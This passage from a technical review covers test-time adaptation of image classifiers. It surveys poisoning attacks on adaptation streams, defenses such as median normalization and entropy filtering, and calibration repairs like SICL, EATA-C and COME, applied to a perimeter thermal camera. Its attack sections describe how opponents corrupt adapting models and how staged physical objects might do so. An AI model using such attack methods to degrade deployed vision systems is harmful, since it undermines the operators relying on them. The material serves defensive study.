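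These attacks assume an opponent who knows the model's current weights and can see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues give the example of a malicious insider and concede that other users' images may be hard to obtain. The opponent doesn't need the training data, and most of the attacks don't require knowing which adaptation method is in use.

The attack's success also depends on the network's design. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, it succeeded 92.8% of the time against a residual network with 28 batch-normalization layers and 79.1% against a VGG network with 16. A Vision Transformer has no batch statistics, so an opponent would have to rely on weight updates or on whatever else the method carries from one image to the next.

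### Attacks with less information

An opponent can attack a model without seeing its weights. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) assumed that the opponent sees neither the weights nor the outputs, but knows roughly what kind of data the model was trained on. With that knowledge, the opponent can train a substitute model, design malicious images against it and submit them to the real model.

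The four methods attacked were Tent; rotation-based test-time training (TTT); DUA, which keeps a running average of the normalization statistics; and RPL, a form of pseudo-labeling that tolerates some wrong labels. Ten malicious images reduced the accuracy of a model using TTT from 76.20% to 41.83%. When malicious images instead made up a tenth of the data, accuracy fell by only 6.13 points. Perhaps the ordinary images in between partly undid the damage.

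Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that both studies may exaggerate the risk. The Distribution Invading Attack requires the opponent to see the model's current weights and other customers' images, which someone using a shared online service normally can't do. Su and colleagues describe Cong's attack as submitting all the malicious images before anyone else uses the service, which an opponent normally couldn't do either. They therefore let the opponent know only the original weights and the model's responses to the opponent's own images, and mixed malicious images into the stream during adaptation.

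The evaluation used seven attacks on CIFAR-10-C and five on ImageNet-C, including versions of the two earlier attacks modified to obey the new rules. The table shows each method's highest error on ordinary users' images when malicious images were spread evenly through the stream.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
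| Unadapted | 43.8% | 43.8% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 61.3% | 72.6% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% | 63.0% | 68.8% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 53.4% | 59.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the attack made Tent perform far worse than no adaptation, but it barely harmed CoTTA and ROID, which both average their weights over time. On ImageNet-C, every method in the table was still more accurate under attack than the unadapted model, so adapting was the better choice for an operator who cared only about average accuracy.

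The Distribution Invading Attack was much less effective under these rules. It raised Tent's error on ImageNet-C by 3.7 points, compared with almost 30 in Wu and colleagues' test. The two studies used different corruption severities, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the attack depended heavily on the original assumptions.

Hiding the current weights from the opponent made little difference. Su and colleagues' opponent built a substitute by imitating the model's responses. Under the strongest attack, Tent's error was 73.9% with the substitute and 73.6% with the real weights. An opponent who had only the original weights and saw no responses could still raise the error to 63.0%. Seeing the other images in the batch was probably more useful to the opponent than knowing the current weights.

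Su and colleagues make a good case that some adaptation methods are harder to attack than the first studies implied, but their evidence concerns average error, which can stay low even when an attack on one important image succeeds. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation*, describe stealthier attacks that cause errors only on selected images and leave the overall mix of predicted labels close to normal.

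### Adversarial images in the stream of a vision-language model

Many online methods for CLIP update neither weights nor batch statistics, but an opponent can still affect them through the examples they store. Sheng and colleagues tested this in their TTA-VLM benchmark by mixing in adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a model mislabel them. They compared the accuracy of seven online methods (one in two versions) on ten datasets, with and without adversarial images in the stream.

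The adversarial images lowered the average accuracy of five of the eight methods by between 1.4 and 1.9 points, and changed that of the other three by about 0.2 points or less. TDA lost 1.6 points, three-quarters of the 2.1 points it had gained over the unadapted model. Two methods, OnZeta and the simpler version of DMN, ended up slightly below the unadapted model.

The harm varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On EuroSAT's satellite images, the simpler version of DMN fell from 35.8% to 14.8%, well below the unadapted model's 23.1%, while its average over the other nine datasets rose slightly. TDA lost 10 points on EuroSAT. Sheng and colleagues suspect that some methods store adversarial images under the wrong class and then compare later images with them. TDA, for example, stores images that CLIP classified with low entropy, which can include images that CLIP confidently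 misclassified.

The researchers designed these images to fool CLIP itself, not to corrupt its adaptation, so the losses are more like a side effect than the result of a deliberate attack on the adaptation. An opponent who targeted the stored examples could presumably do more harm.

### Confidence on the victims' images

None of these poisoning studies appears to have measured ECE, or even average confidence, on the images the opponent wanted the model to get wrong. Sheng and colleagues measured ECE only without adversarial images in the stream. The effect of poisoning on calibration therefore has to be inferred from the changes in accuracy and from what the attacks are designed to achieve.

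An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy, and calibration gets worse unless confidence falls too. In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet-C test, Tent's accuracy fell from about 55% to 25%. If the model was well calibrated before the attack and its average confidence stayed the same, its ECE would be at least 30 points afterward. However, a malicious image that inflates the batch variance tends to lower confidence, much as a higher temperature would. If confidence on the victims' images dropped below the handoff threshold, a human would see them, and the attack would take up the operators' time instead of letting errors through.

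Targeted attacks are more worrying. Wu and colleagues' version tries to minimize $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the chosen wrong label. With three classes, that label can rank first at a confidence just above 0.33, and a human would still check the prediction. But $-\log p$ keeps falling as confidence rises, from 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 to 0.11 at 0.9, so the attack can still reduce it after the label has changed. The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong label ranked first, and that count doesn't show how many of these errors would have cleared a threshold of 0.9.

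An opponent might also change confidence without changing the predicted labels. Suppose malicious images halve the variance in the camera's network, so that the normalization layers divide by a number 1.41 times smaller and the final scores grow in proportion. Scores of 2 and 0 for two classes become 2.83 and 0, and confidence in the top class rises from 0.88 to 0.94. The prediction now skips human review, and a test of accuracy would show no change.

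It is well established that an attacker can alter inputs to manipulate a model's confidence, not just its predicted labels. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) made models heavily overconfident or underconfident without changing their predicted labels, and found that existing defenses had significant limitations. Their attacks don't involve adaptation. When a model adapts by recomputing statistics, however, one image affects the scores of others, and therefore the confidence of those predictions.

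Nguyen and Nguyen provide some direct evidence that poisoning changes confidence, even on images that the opponent isn't trying to misdirect. They compared the entropy of predictions on these images with and without their attack. The average distance between the two distributions was 0.16 to 0.24, depending on the benchmark, and about 0.6 for an older attack that they adapted to the same task. The measure doesn't use labels or show whether entropy rose or fell, so calibration on these images may have improved or worsened.

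### What the defenses recover and cost

Blending in the training statistics is the simplest defense, since an opponent can't change them during use. With 60% of the weight on a training mean of 1, the batch mean of 3 in the earlier example becomes 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.8. The odd image still shifts the mean, but less than half as much.

In Wu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when the training statistics had more than 60% of the weight. They used this weight in the earlier layers and only training statistics in the last few, where the attack distorted the statistics most. With 20 malicious images out of 200, this reduced the attack's success rate against an ordinary network from 100% to about half, with almost no loss of accuracy. Lim and colleagues had already found that blending the two sets of statistics improved accuracy at every batch size, so there is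 little reason not to do it. Blending could worsen calibration, because the recomputed statistics usually gave the lower ECE on corrupted images, but none of these studies checked whether it does.

Park and colleagues replaced the mean with the median, the middle value. In the example with nineteen values of 1 and one of 41, the median is 1, the same as without the malicious image. As long as fewer than half the values are malicious, the median stays within the range of the ordinary ones. The table shows targeted attacks on models with recomputed statistics, and the error without an attack.

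| Benchmark | Malicious images out of 200 | Success, mean | Success, median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Using the median nearly eliminated the attack on ImageNet-C but lowered accuracy by 3 points when there was no attack. In the same test, the attack still succeeded 11.0% and 32.2% of the time against two methods that blend in training statistics. In street-scene segmentation, a single malicious image in a batch of three changed a chosen pixel's label 69% of the time without the median and never with it. The median reduced mean intersection over union without an attack only from 25.4% to 24.2%.

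This protection is incomplete because MedBN still computes the spread as a mean of squared distances, measured from the median. In the example with the value of 41, MedBN divides by 8.9, so the ordinary images remain as compressed as before. This matters for calibration because the divisor affects confidence. Park and colleagues also tried using a median for the spread, which defended well but reduced accuracy too much.

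The guarantee also no longer holds when half of the values are malicious. Nguyen and Nguyen let the opponent supply half of all inputs, a ratio they took from Su and colleagues. On CIFAR-10-C, their attack succeeded 72% to 84% of the time against MedBN, compared with 79% to 96% without the median. The attack was weaker when the opponent supplied a smaller share.

Another defense is to start from a base model trained on adversarial images. Wu and colleagues found that this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks by about 80 percentage points when 8 of the 200 ImageNet-C images were malicious. With 32 malicious images, the attack again succeeded more than 70% of the time. Cong and colleagues tested adversarial training and three other defenses against their own attack, including one that reduces the number of distinct pixel values, and found all four ineffective.

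The effect of an adversarially trained base model on accuracy varies. Wu and colleagues' adversarially trained networks became more accurate than ordinary ones on corrupted images after the statistics were recomputed. But in Sheng and colleagues' benchmark, an adversarially trained version of CLIP averaged 36.2% accuracy on the ten datasets, compared with 55.8% for ordinary CLIP, and most methods that adapt to a single image lowered its accuracy slightly. An operator who switched to that version would lose far more accuracy than adaptation usually gains.

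Many adaptation methods skip images with high entropy because they are unreliable. Su and colleagues measured how much this filter and other safeguards protect plain entropy minimization on CIFAR-10-C. They used two attacks, one with malicious images that the model classifies with high uncertainty and one with images that it confidently mislabels.

| Safeguards | Error, uncertain images | Error, confidently mislabeled images |
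|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Entropy filter | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Filter and altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Filter, altered copies and averaged weights | 19.8% | 20.2% |

The filter halved the error from uncertain images but did little against confidently mislabeled ones, where the model remained less accurate than without adaptation (43.8%). Park and colleagues saw the same weakness in two methods that filter by entropy or confidence. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and still at least 15% afterward, because their entropy tended to be low. Such filters rely on confident predictions being trustworthy, but an opponent can supply images that the model confidently mislabels.

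Training the model to give the same prediction for altered copies of an image helped much more, and so did averaging the weights over time. With all three safeguards, the error under attack was close to Tent's normal 19.7%. But altered copies strengthened Hoang and colleagues' attack, which resubmits ordinary images that the model already gets wrong. Altering an image can disrupt a carefully made perturbation, but the model usually still misclassifies an altered copy of an ordinary image that it got wrong. Averaging the weights reduced the success rate of Nguyen and Nguyen's attack to about 13%, but a modified version of the attack brought it back up to about 41%.

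Resets and monitoring address only influence that persists. Restoring the original weights removes the damage to them but doesn't stop a malicious image from affecting its own batch. A monitor that tests the adapted model on a separate batch of labeled images could detect corrupted weights, but it would miss this effect because the malicious images wouldn't be in that batch. An operator could remove influence within a batch by computing the statistics once, on images collected under supervision, and then keeping them fixed. The model then wouldn't adapt to changes in the weather until someone repeated the procedure.

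### A sensor whose scene an opponent can partly arrange

Most of these studies assume a shared online service where customers upload image files. A fence camera has a single operator, and an opponent can't insert files into its stream without breaking in. But the opponent can influence what appears in front of the camera, which makes some of the studies' assumptions easier to satisfy and others harder.

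An opponent may find it easier to supply a large enough share of the input. Batch normalization averages over positions as well as images, so an object that fills 5% of every frame provides about 5% of the values in the early layers, as much as one whole image in a batch of twenty. The object can stay in view for days. If the system classifies each warm shape separately, the opponent's objects could make up most of its inputs on a quiet night. Su and colleagues assume that an opponent can't take over the stream, which is reasonable for a busy service but not for a camera watching an empty fence.

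An opponent may also have less difficulty seeing the other inputs. Someone standing near the fence can see roughly the scene that the camera records, though not the exact pixel values. More importantly, the opponent may want the model to get an image of their own people or vehicles wrong, so they don't need to guess what another customer will upload.

An opponent could plausibly have partial knowledge of the model, since operators often start from a public network. Su and colleagues' attack on Tent achieved much of its effect using only the original weights. The opponent wouldn't normally see the system's outputs, but might learn something from whether a guard responds.

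The assumption that an opponent controls the pixels is the least likely to hold. The high success rates above come from images that researchers optimized digitally. A real object's appearance changes with distance, weather and viewing angle, and a thermal camera records little fine detail. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that an opponent could put a marker on a physical object, but they tested their markers only on digital images. A 92% success rate on ImageNet-C therefore can't be used to estimate the risk to a fence camera.

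Less precise interference may be a bigger danger because it needs no specially crafted pixels. An opponent who can fill the scene with one kind of object could produce a lopsided batch, and Lim and colleagues found that recomputed statistics fail badly on such batches.

The risk grows if several sensors share model updates. *FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studied a system in which each participant adapts a model to its own inputs and a server averages the results. Malicious inputs at a few participants reduced the performance of the others. In a network of fence cameras, an opponent could in principle weaken the model at the main gate by feeding malicious inputs to a camera on a remote stretch of fence.

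The operators can test their own system without knowing how to design an attack. They could record the same stretch of fence with and without a few staged objects, follow each recording with footage that is as similar as possible, and compare the adapting model's confidence on that later footage. A fixed model's confidence on each later frame would not depend on the earlier frames. If the adapting model moves detections across the 0.9 threshold, labeling them would show whether the staged objects are letting errors past the human.

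## Restoring calibration in classifiers that adapt to a stream

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, uses a single temperature fitted before deployment. A fixed temperature often fails when a model adapts, because the right value depends on both the images and the model, and both keep changing. Newer methods either estimate confidence separately for each image or change the adaptation so that it causes less overconfidence. Several have cut calibration error by half or more, though mostly on corrupted images and fairly short streams.

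### Why a fixed temperature fails

Suppose the thermal camera's operators fit a calibration temperature of 2 in clear weather. A warm shape gets scores of 4 for "person" and 0 for "animal". Dividing by 2 gives 2 and 0, so the confidence is 0.88, and about 88% of such detections are right. A few days of entropy minimization then double all the scores without changing any label. The same shape now scores 8 and 0, and dividing by 2 gives 4 and 0, so the confidence rises to 0.98. The operators now need a temperature of 4 to bring it back to 0.88.

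The operators could correct for that by refitting the temperature on stored labeled images after every update, but images from clear days don't show how often the model is right in fog.

Nam and colleagues compared a fixed temperature with four other ways of setting confidence during adaptation. They used five adaptation methods (Tent, EATA, SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA) on two residual networks, and Tent and SAR on Vision Transformers. In steady streams a single corruption lasted throughout, while in changing streams the corruptions came in runs of varying length. The average ECEs were:

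| Stream | Benchmark | Fixed temperature | Dropout | TransCal | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | CIFAR-10-C | 21.9% | 13.8% | 44.8% | 13.9% | 7.7% |
| Steady | CIFAR-100-C | 13.8% | 12.8% | 22.6% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Steady | ImageNet-C | 17.4% | 16.7% | 19.6% | 14.8% | 10.7% |
| Changing | CIFAR-10-C | 18.3% | 15.9% | 48.1% | 15.4% | 7.1% |
| Changing | CIFAR-100-C | 44.4% | 12.4% | 37.3% | 19.5% | 5.5% |
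| Changing | ImageNet-C | 15.4% | 14.9% | 18.6% | 10.9% | 8.4% |

The dropout method averages predictions from several passes with dropout. TransCal fits a temperature to the original data after reweighting it to resemble the new data, and PseudoCal fits one to artificial examples made by blending test images. SICL, the paper's own method, had the lowest ECE in 63 of the 72 combinations of stream, dataset, network and adaptation method.

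The 44.4% ECE for a fixed temperature on changing CIFAR-100-C streams is an extreme case. It is high because of the residual networks, whose ECEs were between 45% and 61%, while the Vision Transformers had ECEs of only 9.3% and 7.8%. With Tent, ResNet-50 was 45.7% accurate and had an ECE of 51.7%, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 97% even after temperature scaling. On the other two benchmarks, a fixed temperature did slightly better on changing streams than on steady ones. A changing stream therefore doesn't always make a fixed temperature worse, but operators would have no way of knowing whether it had.

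The table leaves out the adapted models' uncorrected confidence, so it doesn't show whether a fixed temperature improved calibration slightly or made it worse. Some results also repeat exactly where they should differ. On ImageNet-C, ten of the twelve fixed-temperature results are identical for steady and changing streams. SICL's two results for Vision Transformers on steady streams, 8.4% and 8.7%, are the same for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. These look like copying errors, so individual figures are worth checking against the published version. The errors probably don't affect the ranking, since SICL's lead is large on most of the benchmarks.

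### How SICL estimates confidence

SICL stands for "Style Invariance as a Correctness Likelihood". It ignores the probability that the model gives its top label and instead measures how easily that label changes. The assumption is that a correct prediction depends on the content of an image, such as the outline of a person, and not on its style, such as contrast or texture. For each image, SICL goes through four steps:

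1. It takes the output of the network's first layer and computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel over all positions. These numbers represent the style.
2. It makes 20 copies with random noise added to $\mu$ and $\sigma$, which changes the style but keeps the spatial pattern. The rest of the network classifies the copies, and SICL records the share $s$ that keep the original label.
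3. It makes more copies with the original style but with noise added to the spatial pattern, which damages the content. It records the share $c$ of these that keep the label.
4. It sets the confidence to $s(1 - c)$.

If $f$ is the original output of a channel, a copy with a new style is

$$f' = \sigma'\,\frac{f - \mu}{\sigma} + \mu'$$

where $\mu'$ and $\sigma'$ are the noisy values.

Suppose the camera labels a warm shape "person". The label stays the same in 19 of the 20 copies with altered style and changes in 18 of the 20 with damaged content. The confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so a human checks the shape. To reach the threshold, the label has to stay the same in at least 18 of the copies with altered style, and if it stays the same in exactly 18, it must change in every damaged copy.

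Discounting labels that survive damage matters most after a collapse. A model that labels everything "animal" keeps that label in every copy, so $s$ and $c$ are both 1 and the confidence is zero. Every case then goes to the human. In the earlier example of a collapsed model with 10% accuracy, this would lower ECE from 89% to 10%. However, SICL can't correct the labels, and Nam and colleagues say that a collapsed model needs better adaptation, not calibration.

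One result suggests that SICL also works when the failure is less complete. ResNet-101 adapted with EATA on steady CIFAR-100-C streams was only 19.4% accurate, the lowest in the comparison, but SICL's ECE was 5.6%.

The split between style and content also helps explain why SICL did better than dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and can destroy content. In a separate experiment, Nam and colleagues got calibration errors more than four times as high when they averaged predictions over copies with noisy content as when they used copies with noisy style.

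But a prediction can stay the same when the style changes and still be wrong. If a warm ventilation duct has roughly the outline of a person, the classifier may label it "person" through every change of contrast and drop the label once noise destroys the outline. SICL would then assign high confidence to the mistake.

SICL's advantage may also be smaller on real shifts. It lowered ECE by only 0.001 on Bahumanya and colleagues' tissue slides, though there may have been little miscalibration to correct.

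### Training for agreement instead of certainty

SICL corrects the confidence that the system reports, but the model keeps adapting as before. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces EATA-C, which changes what the model learns. It distinguishes uncertainty that adaptation can reduce, because the model hasn't yet adjusted to the new conditions, from uncertainty that it can't, because the image itself is ambiguous. Entropy minimization makes the model more confident in both cases, but if fog hides most of a warm shape, even an ideal model should be unsure what it is.

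To tell the two apart, EATA-C classifies each image with the full network and again with a smaller version that skips random layers. If $p$ is the full network's prediction and $p_{\text{sub}}$ the smaller one's, it minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{sub}} \parallel p_{\text{mix}}) + \alpha\, C\, H(p_{\text{sub}})$$

Here $p_{\text{mix}}$ is a weighted average of the two predictions, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the entropy term. $C$ is 1 if the two versions predict the same label and −1 otherwise.

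The divergence term trains the smaller version of the network to match the full one, however confident the full one is. If the full version gives "person" 0.6 and the smaller one gives it 0.9, the term lowers the smaller one's confidence. The entropy term makes predictions more certain when the two versions predict the same label and less certain when they don't, on the assumption that disagreement means the image is ambiguous. EATA-C keeps EATA's filter for unreliable images and its penalty on changing important weights.

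Tan and colleagues ran several methods through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at the highest severity, without resetting the model:

| Method | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 ECE | Vision Transformer accuracy | Vision Transformer ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 17.9% | 12.6% | 39.8% | 7.5% |
| Recomputed statistics | 33.7% | 2.7% | – | – |
| CoTTA | 38.8% | 29.3% | 50.5% | 27.6% |
| SAR | 44.0% | 10.3% | 58.2% | 9.3% |
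| EATA | 48.4% | 14.3% | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| EATA-C | 49.5% | 5.7% | 66.7% | 5.1% |

EATA-C cut EATA's ECE by 60% on ResNet-50 and 65% on the Vision Transformer, and was more accurate on both. On ResNet-50, recomputing the statistics still gave the lowest ECE, but accuracy was almost 16 points lower. On the Vision Transformer, EATA-C was the only method in the table with a lower ECE than the unadapted model.

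The divergence term accounts for most of the improvement. In an ablation on the Vision Transformer, with the model reset before each corruption, the divergence term alone gave 65.6% accuracy and an ECE of 3.3%. The entropy term alone gave 53.4% and 4.1%, and the two together gave 65.9% and 2.5%. These results support the idea that much of the overconfidence comes from rewarding certainty, since the divergence term raises accuracy without rewarding certainty.

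*MIRA* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, November 2026) applies a similar idea to the last layer alone. It computes an image's features once and classifies them with several copies of the final layer, each with random noise in its weights. It then subtracts the average entropy of the separate predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. The difference, called mutual information, measures how much the copies disagree.

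For example, the average probability of "person" is 0.5 whether one copy gives it 0.9 and another 0.1 or both give it 0.5, but the mutual information is 0.37 in the first case and zero in the second. MIRA still minimizes entropy, but it gives less weight to images on which the copies disagree or the average confidence is low. It adjusts the amount of noise for each batch to produce some disagreement while most copies keep the same label.

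MIRA can modify an existing method. These are the results without and with it:

| Method | CIFAR-100-C accuracy | CIFAR-100-C ECE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 67.8% → 68.7% | 6.9% → 4.5% | 36.6% → 39.5% | 4.8% → 3.6% |
| EATA | 65.4% → 68.5% | 5.6% → 4.0% | 40.0% → 43.2% | 5.5% → 5.3% |
| SAR | 67.6% → 68.6% | 6.3% → 5.0% | 36.7% → 39.3% | 3.6% → 2.9% |
| ROID | 69.2% → 69.2% | 7.4% → 5.0% | 44.9% → 45.4% | 7.6% → 3.8% |

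ECE fell in all eight comparisons. It also fell from 5.3% to 3.4% when MIRA modified CoTTA on a CIFAR-100-C stream with changing corruptions. But MIRA didn't make badly calibrated models well calibrated. With Tent on CLIP, it reduced ECE on CIFAR-100-C only from 48.1% to 40.7%.

The weights contributed little to calibration. On a ResNet-34, Tent's ECE was 6.4%. Minimizing entropy over the noisy copies, with all images weighted equally, reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the weights left it at 4.4%. The weights raised accuracy slightly, from 36.4% to 37.0%.

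In the same ablation, Kim and colleagues got the lowest ECE, 3.7%, when they trained the model only to reduce disagreement between the copies, but accuracy fell to 29.8%. ECE alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a repair. Changing two thresholds on CIFAR-100-C moved accuracy by only 0.16 points, but ECE ranged from 2.9% to 6.8%. An operator without labels couldn't tell which thresholds gave the best calibration.

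### Limiting how certain the model can become

*COME*, from Zhang, Bian and colleagues (2025), keeps entropy minimization but gives the model a way to express doubt. It turns the scores $z_k$ for $K$ classes into an "opinion", which consists of a share $b_k$ for each class and a share $u$ for "I do not know":

$$\alpha_k = e^{\max(z_k,\,0)}, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad b_k = \frac{\alpha_k - 1}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

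COME divides a total of 1 into a share for each class and a share for "I do not know". Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "person", "animal" and "vehicle" give shares of 0.58, 0.15 and 0, and 0.27 for "I do not know". COME minimizes the entropy of all four shares, so an update can lower entropy by raising either the "I do not know" share or the share of a class.

In practice, models start out confident, so the updates would usually shrink $u$. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 reduces $u$ from 0.27 to 0.05. COME should therefore keep $u$ close to its value in the unadapted model. It does this indirectly, by treating the length of the score vector as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient then doesn't push the model to scale up all the scores, which is the easiest way for Tent to lower entropy without correcting any labels.

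A fixed length also limits confidence. The scores 2, 1 and 0 have a length of $\sqrt{5}$, and no three scores of that length can give a confidence above 0.89. The shape in this example would therefore still go to a human. The limit isn't strict, because a change to the shared weights can alter the length as a side effect. Because the length comes from the model's own scores, COME can't remove overconfidence that was there from the start.

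On ImageNet-C images with snow, Tent and SAR first gained accuracy and then collapsed, while versions that used COME kept improving. Zhang and colleagues report improvements of up to 34.5% in accuracy and 15.1% in the false positive rate. The false positive rate depends on how well the model's uncertainty separates good predictions from bad ones, so improving it doesn't show that predictions made with 0.9 confidence are right 90% of the time.

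Amin and Kim limit certainty by giving each image its own temperature, which they call a certainty regularizer. The temperature increases with how far the prediction's entropy exceeds the average entropy on the training data. It also increases as the score vector gets shorter relative to the typical length in training, since short vectors suggest that an image resembles none of the classes.

The adaptation uses two copies of the network, a teacher and a student. The teacher classifies each image, the regularizer softens its prediction, and the student learns to match the softened prediction. Finally, the method divides the student's scores by the batch's average temperature. Besides the improvement on Office-Home's art images, the method lowered ECE to 7.2% on clip art and 6.0% on product photographs, both less than a third of the unadapted model's ECE.

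However, the temperature in those experiments is never below 1.2, so the method softens every prediction whether or not the model is overconfident. On Office-Home's real-world photographs, ECE rose from 0.2% for the unadapted model to 0.7% with the method. That increase is harmless, but the same softening could make calibration much worse in a model that is already underconfident. The length of the score vector also has little effect on the temperature. In Amin and Kim's example, the image that hardly resembles either class gets a temperature of 2.57, and the one that strongly resembles both gets 2.43.

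### Averaging several adapted networks

Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift (BACS; Zhou and Levine, 2021) adapts ten separately trained networks and averages their predictions to offset each network's overconfidence. If six networks assign "person" a probability of 0.98 and the other four assign "animal" 0.98, the averaged probability of "person" is only about 0.6.

BACS adapts all of a network's weights $\theta$ by minimizing

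$$\frac{\tilde{\alpha}}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} H_j(\theta) - \log q(\theta)$$

where $H_j$ is the entropy on image $j$ and $\tilde{\alpha}$ sets the strength of the entropy term. The distribution $q$ describes which weights fit the training data well, so the second term penalizes updates that move away from them. The supplier has to estimate $q$ for each network during training, but the method doesn't need the training images afterward.

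| Benchmark | Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent, one network | 84.3% | 11.2% | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10-C | BACS, one network | 84.8% | 11.2% | 0.259 |
| CIFAR-10-C | Tent, ten networks | 87.3% | 2.9% | 0.187 |
| CIFAR-10-C | BACS, ten networks | 87.8% | 3.0% | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-C | Tent, one network | 57.1% | 3.4% | 0.554 |
| ImageNet-C | BACS, one network | 58.1% | 4.3% | 0.553 |
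| ImageNet-C | Tent, ten networks | 62.4% | 10.1% | 0.513 |
| ImageNet-C | BACS, ten networks | 63.0% | 8.3% | 0.496 |

On CIFAR-10-C, averaging cut ECE by almost three-quarters and the penalty $q$ had no effect on ECE, so averaging ten networks adapted with Tent would have been enough to improve calibration. On ImageNet-C, where the single networks were probably no longer overconfident, averaging raised ECE. The full method still had the best accuracy and Brier score there, so its predictions were better overall. A temperature below 1 might correct the underconfidence, but choosing it would require labels.

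### A correction trained before deployment

In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (October 2026), Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao described a repair called Drift-TTA that does most of its learning in advance. They found that the more severely an image is corrupted, the further a transformer's internal values move from the path they take through the layers on clean images. They kept the network's own weights fixed and trained small added branches, called adapters, to bring those values back to that path.

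One version learns from pairs of clean and corrupted images. Another needs no clean images because it takes images that are already corrupted, corrupts them further and learns to undo the added damage. Neither version needs labels. The researchers tested the adapters on each type of corruption after training them only on the other 14.

After training, the adapters can stay fixed too. Alternatively, the system can tune their strength online by minimizing entropy. This changes only 36 numbers in a Vision Transformer or 24 in CLIP, and the system restores them after each batch. Comparing the two options gives an unusually direct test of what entropy minimization does to calibration. The table shows the ECE at the highest severity:

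| Model and benchmark | Unadapted | Clean pairs, fixed | Clean pairs, tuned | No clean images, fixed | No clean images, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10-C | 13.5% | 11.7% | 8.2% | 14.5% | 10.7% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100-C | 10.1% | 8.5% | 8.1% | 10.0% | 9.5% |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet-C | 11.5% | 17.8% | 13.0% | 17.4% | 14.7% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-10-C | 4.9% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
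| CLIP, CIFAR-100-C | 6.3% | 10.3% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| CLIP, ImageNet-C | 4.1% | 4.5% | 12.9% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

Tuning lowered ECE in every test on the Vision Transformers, but on ImageNet-C it nearly tripled CLIP's ECE when the adapters were trained on clean pairs. This is probably because the Vision Transformers were underconfident, so raising their confidence brought it closer to their accuracy. On ImageNet-C fog, the unadapted Vision Transformer was 65.7% accurate with an ECE of 48.1%. It can't have been overconfident at every confidence level, because its average confidence would then have been the sum of those figures, about 114%.

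On ImageNet-C, every version of the repair left the Vision Transformer with a higher ECE than no adaptation. The paper's favorable summary compares Drift-TTA only with two other adaptation methods, whose ECEs on that benchmark were 33.4% for the Vision Transformer and 18.0% for CLIP. It also uses whichever of the fixed and tuned versions had the lower ECE in each case, a choice that an operator would need labels to make.

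The accuracy gains are easier to rely on. On CIFAR-100-C, the tuned adapters raised the Vision Transformer's accuracy from 61.6% to 78.2% when trained on clean pairs and to 74.9% when trained without clean images. However, the adapters trained without clean images lowered accuracy on impulse noise from 54.1% to 45.3%.

### Costs, collapse and poisoned inputs

These repairs differ in what the model's supplier has to provide and in how much computation they need during use. (Repairs for CLIP, such as the matching of distorted views by Choi and colleagues, mostly avoid the problem of accumulated updates by restoring the prompt after each image.)

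| Method | Needed beyond the trained model | Work during use | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | Labeled images | Almost none | None |
| SICL | Nothing | About 40 extra partial passes per image | None |
| EATA-C | Training with random layer-skipping, 2,000 unlabeled images from familiar conditions | More predictions than Tent, fewer gradient steps | 1 to 4 points above EATA |
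| MIRA | Nothing | 1.8 times the unadapted model's running time (Tent takes 1.2) | 0 to 3 points above the method it modifies |
| COME | Nothing | About the same as entropy minimization | Up to 34.5% higher |
| Certainty regularizer | Two averages from the training data | A teacher and a student network | Higher in most tests |
| BACS | Ten networks and their weight distributions | Ten times that of one network | About half a point above ten Tent networks |
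| Drift-TTA | Clean or corrupted images, without labels | One pass, plus gradient steps if tuned | 12 to 17 points above the unadapted models on CIFAR-100-C, if tuned |

SICL is the easiest to add to an existing system because it changes neither the labels nor the weights. Its 40 passes per image need no gradients but may still be too many for a small processor at a fence. Five copies of each kind, instead of 20, were enough to keep average ECE below 10% on CIFAR-100-C. MIRA runs faster but uses 3.7 times as much memory as the unadapted ResNet-34, compared with 2.2 times for Tent.

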